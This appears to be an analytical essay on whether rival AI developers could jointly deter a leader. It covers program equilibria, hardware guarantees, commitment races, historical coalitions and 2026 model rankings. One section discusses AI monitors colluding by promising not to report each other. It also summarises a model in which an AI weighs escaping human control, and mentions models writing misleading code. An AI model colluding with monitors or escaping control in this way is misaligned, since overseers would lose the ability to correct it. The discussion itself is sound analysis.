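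Two copies of this program will cooperate if they search far enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, it is provable that if a proof of the copies' cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists.

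Duclaux and colleagues also showed that this suspicious program defects against its trusting counterpart, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The trusting program cooperates, and both results hold however long the programs search for proofs. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

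A pact's default would also matter when agents can't tell whether an attack has occurred. Waiting for proof of an attack may let it succeed, but punishing a suspect unless its innocence can be proven may start a war because of an ambiguous log file.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does, much as tit for tat copies an opponent's last move. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, and each program back up the chain then copies that cooperation. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain averages about 20 steps. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with a program that always defects.

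With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the simulations multiply. If each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending without starting others, it starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth round has more than 600. This is a difficulty for coalition deterrence, which always involves at least three players.

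DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, solved the problem with shared random numbers, which make all the copies at the same depth stop together. They also kept programs from learning their depth, because a program that knew it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. In their version, cheating can still gain a program at most about 11 per cent of the largest payoff in the game if the stopping probability is 5 per cent, or about 2 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

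### Sharing secrets with allies only

The followers may have to show one another that they can punish A, which could give away how they would do it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries close to war over territory. The first country could avoid the war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. The first country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

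The proposed solution is conditional disclosure. An agent reveals its secrets only to agents whose programs commit them to the agreed plan, so the punishers can share information with one another and withhold it from a cheat. For example, B could tell C about a security flaw in A's data centres without giving A a chance to fix it. To be deterred, A would still have to believe in the punishment without seeing how it worked.

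DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that efficient outcomes are always possible when players can make their disclosures conditional, which isn't true when they can only disclose unconditionally. The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure and that everyone trusts the same source of random numbers. Reading an agent's code may also reveal its secrets before it has agreed to share them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other in full but report only their commitments and decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

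They wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and power of commitment that their theorem requires.

### Real agents are harder to read

A developer can publish a neural network's weights without revealing what the network would do in a crisis, because the decision rule is spread across billions of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together to make this possible.

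Duclaux and colleagues show that the effect of such programs depends heavily on whether players can read them. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the stable outcomes, at least those without deliberate randomness, are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. In case 2, B and C would submit as before.

Testing an agent from outside solves only part of this problem, because the developer can make the agent behave differently in cases the tests don't cover. According to Duclaux and colleagues, tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from the real situation. B would therefore have to convincingly fake an attack by A to test whether C's agent would retaliate.

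Partial information is more useful in case 1, where B needs to be only 25 per cent confident in C. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased cooperation.

A developer could instead put the pact in a short, ordinary program that others can check line by line. The program would control the response instead of the network. But it would still need a way to detect whether A had attacked. If it relied on a neural network for that, the others would have to trust that network.

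Language models can already read and write programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, even with comments and descriptive names removed. At that rate, an agent judging four partners would be right about all of them only 60 per cent of the time. Newer models may be better at both reading code and disguising it. When told to deceive, models in the study already wrote code designed to mislead its reader.

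Other recent experiments let agents make contracts. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model agents propose contracts, or mediators that can act for them, and then vote on which to adopt. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets agents negotiate their own terms and uses another model as a judge. Either arrangement could help followers if they could protect the judge or mediator from A.

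Without strong enforcement, agents may not keep their commitments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient. Instructing them not to do so, or having them interact repeatedly, made them more reliable, but often with a substantial loss of value. The paper concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary, partly because owners may also profit when their agents break contracts.

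### Owners and hidden systems

Even a perfectly readable agent commits its owner only if the owner can't overrule it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code changes made after inspection among the difficulties for program equilibrium. In case 2, B's owner has a reason to make such a change once A has moved, because switching off its agent saves it 1 unit. If A expects this, the agent's promise to punish deters A no more than the owner's own promise would.

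An agent might punish A before the agent's owner could intervene. This would work for a cyberattack that takes seconds but not for an embargo, which the owner would have months to lift.

The agent also has to control every system its developer could use to break the commitment. A could publish an agent that keeps every promise, then attack with another system that nobody has seen. C could publish an agent that punishes A, then use a second one to repair the damage. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that it is difficult to prove that the code a player has shared governs its behaviour. To rule out a second system, the others would need to know about all of A's important chips and what was running on them.

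### Chips that enforce rules

Special hardware might help with both problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If the rules required a particular agent to keep running, the owner couldn't quietly replace it.

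Rivals would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each build a guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs didn't match. Each bloc could also supply its own tamper-resistant case, one inside the other. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's parts, and other countries could trust the device as long as the two blocs weren't colluding.

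Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, a cheat that had tampered with 1,000 devices would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that had tampered with 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. But a cheat may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. It might also stockpile chips that lack the guarantee processor, so Aarne and Petrie want a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for violations.

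The chips are designed on the assumption that retaliation can deter any tampering that others detect. They therefore partly depend on a coalition's willingness to punish and can't replace it.

Hardware might help most by making punishment easier. Guarantee processors, like the off-switches in the Multi-Sovereign strategy, could shut down A's data centres after a breach. If A still needed those chips, case 2 could become case 1.

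### When a pact fires by mistake

A binding threat is dangerous if the agents misread what A is doing, because the followers can't reconsider. Suppose that without a pact there is a 10 per cent chance that A will move, so each follower expects 4.5 units on average. Suppose also that a pact would deter A completely, but a false alarm would start a fight that leaves each follower with −1. The pact is worth having only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 8 per cent. If A is 50 per cent likely to move without a pact, the followers can accept a false-alarm chance of up to 42 per cent.

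B and C could require both agents to detect an attack independently before either responds. If each raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, both do so once in 400 times. They will also miss more real attacks: if each notices an attack 90 per cent of the time, both notice it 81 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter A. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 64 per cent, and A moves. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, as would followers that share an intelligence report.

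### Commitment races

A can make binding commitments too. Suppose it sets up its systems to go ahead whatever anyone threatens. If B and C haven't yet bound themselves, they will see that a threat can no longer stop A and that punishing would leave them with −1, so they submit. If they have already bound themselves and A knows it, A is better off holding back. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other.

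*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the race to commit first as a danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to believable threats and make threats of their own when they expect others to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. Being first depends mainly on what each side has learned about the other, and less on clock time.

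The pressure to commit early leads agents to commit before they have thought enough. In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each commit to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of what counts as bullying differ slightly, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because agents may make their commitments before they are wise enough to foresee the danger.

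In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gave a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs each create a successor that will demand 60 per cent of a resource. It takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise.

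The longer verification takes, the more likely it is that A and the followers both commit before seeing what the other has done. If each commits at a random moment during the same year, the chance of this is 16 per cent when verification takes a month and about 4 per cent when it takes a week.

A has an advantage in this race because it can commit alone, while B and C first have to find each other, agree on terms and inspect each other's agents. They could offset this by starting early, before anyone knows which developer will lead. At that stage even A might sign the agreement, since it could turn out to be a follower.

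The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes using safe Pareto improvements to reduce the damage when agents' commitments conflict. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever their original strategies. For instance, two agents could agree that if their demands are incompatible, they will look for a less destructive outcome than the one they had threatened. In one of the center's examples, both agents then try to take over, but neither sets off a doomsday device.

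This could weaken deterrence if a first mover expected to benefit from it. If A stood to lose only 2 units instead of 5, the chance of punishment would have to be above 83 per cent to deter it, rather than above 67 per cent. The agenda says that agents may demand more when they expect a conflict to do less harm, and that others will accept the arrangement only if it doesn't encourage this. It treats the right conditions as an open question.

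### Would the pact serve the owners?

Developers B and C would want the pact in advance but regret it after A had moved. Any binding threat works this way, and their regret wouldn't mean that their agents had betrayed them. The interests of owners and agents diverge more seriously if the agents have aims of their own.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion, so they study agents that read each other. Developers often use one AI system to check another, and two systems that could make binding promises might promise not to report each other. The transparency that would help B's and C's agents act together against A could also help those agents act together against B and C themselves.

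The owners would also give up some control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns 1 unit in each period and doesn't mind harming people. It values each period 1 per cent less than the one before and faces a 1 per cent chance per period that people will switch it off. Staying under human control is worth about 50 units to this agent. Escaping for good is worth 99, minus whatever it loses in the struggle, so it should try to escape if it would lose less than about 49.

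If an owner disables the off-switch to make a threat more believable, such an agent escapes the owner's control without having to resist. It would be safer to remove the off-switch only from a simple program with no other powers, such as one that cuts off A's access to certain services. The owner could then still switch off its more capable agents, but the coalition could not rely on those agents to carry out a punishment that the owner no longer wanted.

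## Do rivals join against a leader? The historical record

States have never had agents that could bind them to punish a first mover. Their history therefore shows how rivals behave when only treaties, fear and self-interest can unite them.

### Europe and elsewhere

The best evidence for the theory that rivals block any state close to dominance comes from modern Europe. Spain, France and Germany each came close to dominating the continent, and coalitions eventually defeated them all. But scholars built the theory largely on European history, so Europe isn't an independent test of it.

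*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency towards balance. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents the cases, which range from ancient Assyria to East Asia before 1900 and include Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas.

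Kaufman and colleagues counted an alliance or arms build-up as balancing only if its purpose was to stop a state from dominating the whole system. If a state joined the strongest power against a local enemy, they counted that as bandwagoning. They also asked separately whether states tried to balance and whether a balance resulted, because a coalition can form and still lose. In many of their cases, one state came to dominate the rest.

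Balancing may fail for several reasons. States far from the danger leave the balancing to states closer to it. Rulers often can't tell which of several ambitious states is the most dangerous, and weakening an old leader may help a new one rise. In Europe, new powers from outside, such as Russia and the United States, entered the system and restored the balance. Frontier AI may have no such outsiders, since most of the countries that could afford to build it are already involved.

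These results count against any general law of balancing, but they are weaker evidence about deterrence, because a ruler who expects a coalition and decides not to attack leaves no war in the record. The eight systems also aren't a random sample. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and similarly concluded that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, in a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009). He thought a weak version might hold, in which states feel pressure to balance but a balance doesn't necessarily follow.

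Groups of three may be an exception. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that in three historical systems of three great powers each, including China's Three Kingdoms, the two weaker powers tended strongly to ally against the strongest. This fits the formal models, in which all three actors are essential as long as none holds half of the total. The study also finds that such systems are especially prone to devastating wars and that when one power collapses, the other two hurry to seize what it had.

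### Land powers and sea powers

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), which covers the last five centuries, adds a distinction that may matter more for AI. It reports that great powers systematically opposed any land power that came close to dominating Europe. They did not systematically oppose weaker leading land powers, or sea powers that threatened to dominate the wider world.

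At sea, greater strength even seems to have made opposition less likely. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that when power was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory, so other states could profit from trading with the leader and had less reason to fear invasion.

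In its ordinary business, an AI leader looks more like a sea power. It sells services around the world, takes no territory, and shares the benefits of its lead with its customers. If followers treat it as states treated sea powers, more of them will become its partners as its lead grows, whereas coalition deterrence needs them to join forces against it.

But this resemblance could mislead the followers. A fleet can't occupy a continent, whereas the system A rents to customers might also be able to break into their data centres. So A could attract partners as a sea power does and still be able to take what they own.

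### How Qin defeated its rivals one at a time

Chinese states balanced against one another for three centuries before one of them conquered the rest. Hui (2004) compares the China of 656–221 BC with the Europe of 1495–1815 in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*. In 656 BC an alliance led by the state of Qi checked the expansion of Chu. Three centuries later Qi twice rescued Wei's neighbours when Wei attacked them, and in 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi. Yet by 221 BC Qin had conquered all the other states. Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, also asks why other states could balance against Wei and Qi but not against Qin.

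Qin was a fairly weak state in the far west until it began reforms in 356 BC. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, granted land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. It also became much more aggressive.

| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

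Qin won 47 of those 51 wars. Other states allied against it in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did no lasting damage. Meanwhile, Qin's six main rivals kept attacking one another, which accounted for 27 of the 95 wars.

At first Qin didn't look like the main danger. Qi was stronger until about 288 BC, and Qin turned the other states' balancing against Qi. After Qi's defeat in 284 BC, Qin was the obvious threat, but Han and Wei had already lost their best troops. Zhao still had a strong army and used it to expand elsewhere. When Qin wanted to attack Chu in 279 BC, Zhao agreed to a peace that protected Qin's rear. Zhao fought Qin only when Qin attacked it in 262 BC, and suffered a crushing defeat two years later.

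Qin also used fraud and bribery to break up alliances. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6. Chu attacked in anger and lost, and Qi did not help. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin's army. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

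That last alliance is also a useful check on the formal models. By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together were no longer its equal. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a coalition cannot win against an actor with more than half of all resources. Yet this alliance won ten years later, so half of the territory wasn't the sharp threshold the model assumes. Hui thinks Qin's final victory became more or less inevitable only after the alliance broke up.

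For most of a century, Qin's rivals were strong enough to stop it but unwilling to do so, and until 284 BC they also misjudged which state was the main threat. By the time they all recognized the danger from Qin, they were losing the strength to stop it. Qin had little reason to expect joint punishment at any stage. The equivalent in AI would be a group of developers that watches A, the current leader, while B, which is behind, grows stronger and helps them restrain A.

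### The coalitions against Napoleon

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five British-led coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815. France broke up the first four before the fifth defeated it.

Scholars disagree about why states kept leaving the coalitions against Napoleon. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued that his threats and rewards persuaded many of them to side with France or to hide. Whiteneck replies that most left only after losing to France in battle: Austria after Hohenlinden and Austerlitz, Prussia after Jena, and Russia after Friedland. Spain joined France when its only alternative was conquest. On this reading, most of the states that left were defeated opponents who returned to the fight as soon as they could.

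Whiteneck has the better explanation for Austria. Prussia's behaviour is harder to excuse. It stayed neutral in 1805 while France beat Austria and Russia, then accepted Hanover from Napoleon. It fought France and lost the next year, when Austria was out of the war.

Together the allies had more than enough strength, but they rarely used it all at once. A simple model of attrition, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, shows how this can lead to defeat. In the model, the square of the winner's remaining strength equals the difference between the squares of the two sides' starting strengths. Suppose a leader has 100 units and three opponents have 55 each. If the opponents fight together, they have 165 units against 100 and win with 131 left. If the leader fights them one at a time, it beats all three, with 84 units left after the first battle, 63 after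 the second and 30 after the third.

The model leaves out recovery between wars, which led to Napoleon's defeat. Hui points out that Napoleon needed the states he defeated as allies, so he couldn't destroy their armies. Prussia, Russia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 600,000 men, allies provided half of them. Qin had sent an army of the same size against Chu, drawn entirely from its own population. Qin also killed huge numbers of defeated soldiers so that its rivals could not recover.

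The coalition also had a member that France couldn't reach. Britain was at war with France for 22 of these years, compared with about 13 each for Russia and Austria and 8 for Prussia. Britain paid its allies £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million over the next ten years. Whiteneck argues that British involvement reversed the choice facing a continental state threatened by France. The table gives his ranking of that state's outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

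| | Without British leadership | With British leadership |
|---|---|---|
| The state joins the coalition | 1 | 4 |
| The state stays out | 2 | 1 |

The rankings express Whiteneck's argument but don't prove it. British money didn't prevent the defeats of 1805 and 1809, and the final coalition won only after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia. Still, a coalition of AI developers would probably also need at least one member that A couldn't disable early and that could compensate the others for their losses.

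The allies couldn't combine their strength in time, even though revolutionary France was an unmistakable threat and they were willing to fight more often than their critics claim. Napoleon expected to beat them separately, and for years he did, so the prospect of a coalition didn't deter him even though a coalition eventually defeated him.

### The sanctions that left out oil

The League of Nations tried to replace such improvised coalitions with a standing pledge. Its two best-known failures, against Japan and Italy, were tests of collective security rather than of whether rivals join against a leader, because neither country was close to dominating the other great powers.

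In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and used the incident as an excuse to occupy the region. The League of Nations asked Japan to withdraw and then sent a commission of inquiry. By the time the commission reported, in October 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state. The League adopted the report in February 1933, and Japan responded by leaving. The League never imposed economic sanctions.

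The League of Nations' members knew within days that Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, though they took more than a year to settle who was to blame. They weren't willing to act. Britain had Asian colonies to protect and a depression at home, and the American government opposed sanctions. The members may also have been too weak to stop Japan, because the United States and the Soviet Union, whose help would have mattered most near Manchuria, didn't belong to the League.

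The League did much more when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within days it found Italy guilty of aggression, and in November about fifty states stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned the export of some raw materials to Italy, such as rubber and tin. But the ban did not cover oil, coal or steel, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

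Members left out oil partly because the United States could have supplied it instead. British and French ministers also feared that Mussolini would answer an oil embargo with war, and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December the two foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Newspapers published it, and the outcry forced Hoare to resign. Italy took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

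Here the League's members had notice and very likely enough strength, since Britain alone could have closed the canal. But they were unwilling to use the measures that would have worked quickly. The ban on Italian goods might eventually have exhausted Italy's reserves, but the invasion took only seven months. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Among AI developers, a ban on selling A new chips would resemble the ban on Italian goods, because A could keep using the chips it had. Cutting off electricity to A's data centres would be more like an oil embargo, and A would be more likely to retaliate.

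### Waiting for others, and joining for gain

The great powers kept waiting for one another to act as Germany rearmed. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told Britain's prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. In 1939 Stalin said that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire.

In 1914 the main powers rushed to support their allies, but in the 1930s they held back. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to beliefs about whether attack or defence had the advantage, and argue that both generations were almost exactly wrong. Before 1914, leaders remembered short wars and expected quick victories, but defence had become stronger. In the 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and thought they could wait, just as attacking was becoming easier.

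Ideology is a weaker explanation for the failure of France and the Soviet Union to combine in the 1930s, because republican France had allied with tsarist Russia before 1914. Poland's position between the Soviet Union and Germany can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin shared a border with Hitler from September 1939 and still left the fighting to others. But Christensen and Snyder developed their theory to explain these same two wars, so the wars can't confirm it. They also did little to test the possibility that leaders in the 1930s avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the outbreak of war in 1914.

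AI developers have no previous war to learn from, but they have recent experience. Those who have always seen rivals catch up within months may think it is safe to wait, and that could stop being true without anyone noticing.

Other states want to profit from the leader's success. Schweller argues that states usually balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get more, so a state may join the stronger side even if nobody is threatening it. Italy did this in June 1940, when it attacked France, which Germany had almost beaten.

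Bandwagoning looks more or less common depending on how it is defined. Stephen Walt, the best-known defender of the claim that states mostly balance, treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, which leaves out opportunists like Mussolini. Whiteneck doesn't count states that joined France after losing to it as bandwagoners. Weak governments complicate the question further because they sometimes side with a powerful state to protect themselves from enemies at home.

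The motive of the leader's ally matters to a coalition mainly because it determines what might change the ally's mind. A state that takes the Vassal's Wager hopes to be safe, so a coalition could win it over by offering better protection. An opportunist wants a share of the winnings, so the coalition would have to offer it more than the leader does.

### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No coalition formed to take them away, and America didn't use its lead to stop others from building their own. The Soviet Union responded with its own bomb programme, helped by its spies. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, although it was America's closest ally. In April 1949 much of western Europe joined the United States in NATO. Like the states in Levy and Thompson's study of sea powers, these countries allied with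 the leader, mainly because they were more afraid of the Soviet army than of the United States.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency that would control dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and with punishments that no state could veto. America would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused to accept these controls while America still had its bombs.

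Some people wanted to use America's nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. But America had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response, so this decisive technology did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack abhorrent, and their leaders may have thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

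This case therefore doesn't show that a coalition can restrain a leader, or that a leader will restrain itself when it could win. The Soviet Union's own army was probably enough to make an attack unattractive. An AI leader's position might also improve faster than America's did, because copying a trained model is far easier than producing plutonium for another bomb.

### How far the comparison goes

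There have been only a few serious attempts to dominate a whole system of states, and each took place in unusual circumstances. Levy and Thompson warn that the European and global systems of the last five centuries had distinctive arrangements that probably don't generalise to other systems.

Historical rivals had much more time to respond than AI developers may have. Qin took 135 years from its first reforms to its final conquest, and the wars with France lasted more than two decades. European states could lose several wars, rebuild their armies and try again. If an AI lead grows over months, followers who react as slowly as most of these states did will be too late.

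Conquerors also had to take and govern territory. Armies weaken as they move away from home, and Napoleon never absorbed most of what he won. Qin did better because it could turn conquered states into provinces that its own officials ran. A developer that seized data centres might be able to use the chips much sooner than a conqueror could use new territory, and stolen model weights need no governing.

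The followers in AI could find it easier to unite against a leader, however, because distance would not protect any of them. States far from Qin or France could hope that the danger would never reach them, but an attack over computer networks can reach every developer equally easily.

Companies also have an option that states rarely had. The owners of B can sell it to A at a good price and keep the money, even if the sale gives A the strength to dominate everyone else.

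## How long do leads last, and can rivals see them?

Qin's rivals could count its armies and had decades to respond. In the autumn of 2026, an AI developer could hold first place for only a few weeks, and outsiders could not see all of the strongest systems. Short leads make coalition deterrence easier because a first mover has less time to use its advantage, but hidden leads make it harder.

### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

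Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, combines nine tests of coding, science, general knowledge and office work into an Intelligence Index. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the highest-scoring models. The table shows which model scored highest at four points that autumn.

| Date | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 66, on an older version of the index |
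| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 |

The September score comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Google led by one point in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and held the lead for three weeks at most. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. It scored 61, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed it third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

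Google's year also shows how quickly a large developer can recover. In April, its best model tied for first with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Its rivals then released stronger models, while Google went more than seven months without a new flagship. By late September, Google's old flagship scored 30 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon, which also scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

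Chinese developers are further behind. Their best models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. On 27 October the top model of this kind was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced but not yet released the weights. It scored 46, which was 12 points below Opus 5.5. The highest score rose by 7 points in the following month. At that pace 12 points would take less than two months, but this probably underestimates the gap. Fable 5.2 costs 2.6 times as much per task as Opus 5.5, so Anthropic got part of the rise by letting its model do more work on each question.

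The gap between countries is much larger in computing power. According to CFR, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Companies have built a great deal more capacity since then.

A coalition's strength may depend on how the American share of computing power is divided among companies, which national totals don't show. Suppose A, an American company, has 30 per cent of the world's computing power, other American companies have 45 per cent, and China and the rest of the world have 25 per cent. China and the rest of the world couldn't match A by themselves, but with the other American companies they would have 70 per cent. If the American government instead took A's side and brought the other companies with it, China and the rest of the world would face a bloc with 75 per cent.

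### Scores, chips and usable power

Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the tests in its index in late October, and the effect on the scores is a good reason not to read too much into small gaps. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Argon had been level with GPT-6 Astra in September but was 7 points behind it on the new version. The gaps may have widened because some developers had tuned their models to the public tests, whereas 60 per cent of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. The ranking also depends on which tasks the testers choose, and a first mover needs to do well only on the tasks that its plan requires. In late October, for example, Google led the general index while Anthropic led on coding.

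A score also describes only one copy of a model working on one task, but what a developer can do with the model depends on how many copies it can run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average price of $26.54 per task, against $6.44 for Neon. A million dollars therefore buys about 38,000 tasks from Fable 5.2 or 155,000 from Neon, which scores 4 points less. Neon, the third-ranked model, might be the better tool for a job that needs many adequate copies, such as searching thousands of networks for a weakness. These are customer prices, though, and a developer's own costs may be quite different.

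Chips are a better guide to how many copies and experiments a developer can run, but they don't show how good its methods are. Neither measure includes other things that would decide a conflict, such as armed forces, money and control of territory. A company can lead every ranking and still depend on a government that can punish it. Anthropic had one of the best models in early 2026 when the Pentagon, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, designated it a supply chain risk. CFR adds that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time.

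The four conditions for deterrence are about this usable power, and nobody publishes an index of it.

### Are leads growing?

The strongest evidence that a lead might compound comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. They are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

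METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

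Faster progress at one company widens its lead only if the others don't speed up as much. Suppose company A now makes 1.9 years of progress each year, measured at the old pace, and company B makes 1.4. A's lead then grows each year by six months of progress at the old pace. If both make 1.9, the lead doesn't grow. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

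Some of the acceleration was common to the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of capability have sped up since 2023. The best explanation in its data is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They brought a one-off jump, and their scores have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. All the main developers now make such models. A technique that spreads this easily speeds up every developer and gives little advantage to the company that had it first.

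Even if all developers speed up equally, followers can lose ground if their delay in copying stays the same. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half of the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that the best public models manage up to 27 hours. At that rate, a follower six months behind can do tasks of about 8.5 hours. If the length doubled half as fast, the same follower could do tasks of about 15 hours. Under the earlier rule, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, four followers who copy everything can together keep level with the leader only if they are no more than about seven months behind. Applying the rule this way treats task length as if it were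 strength.

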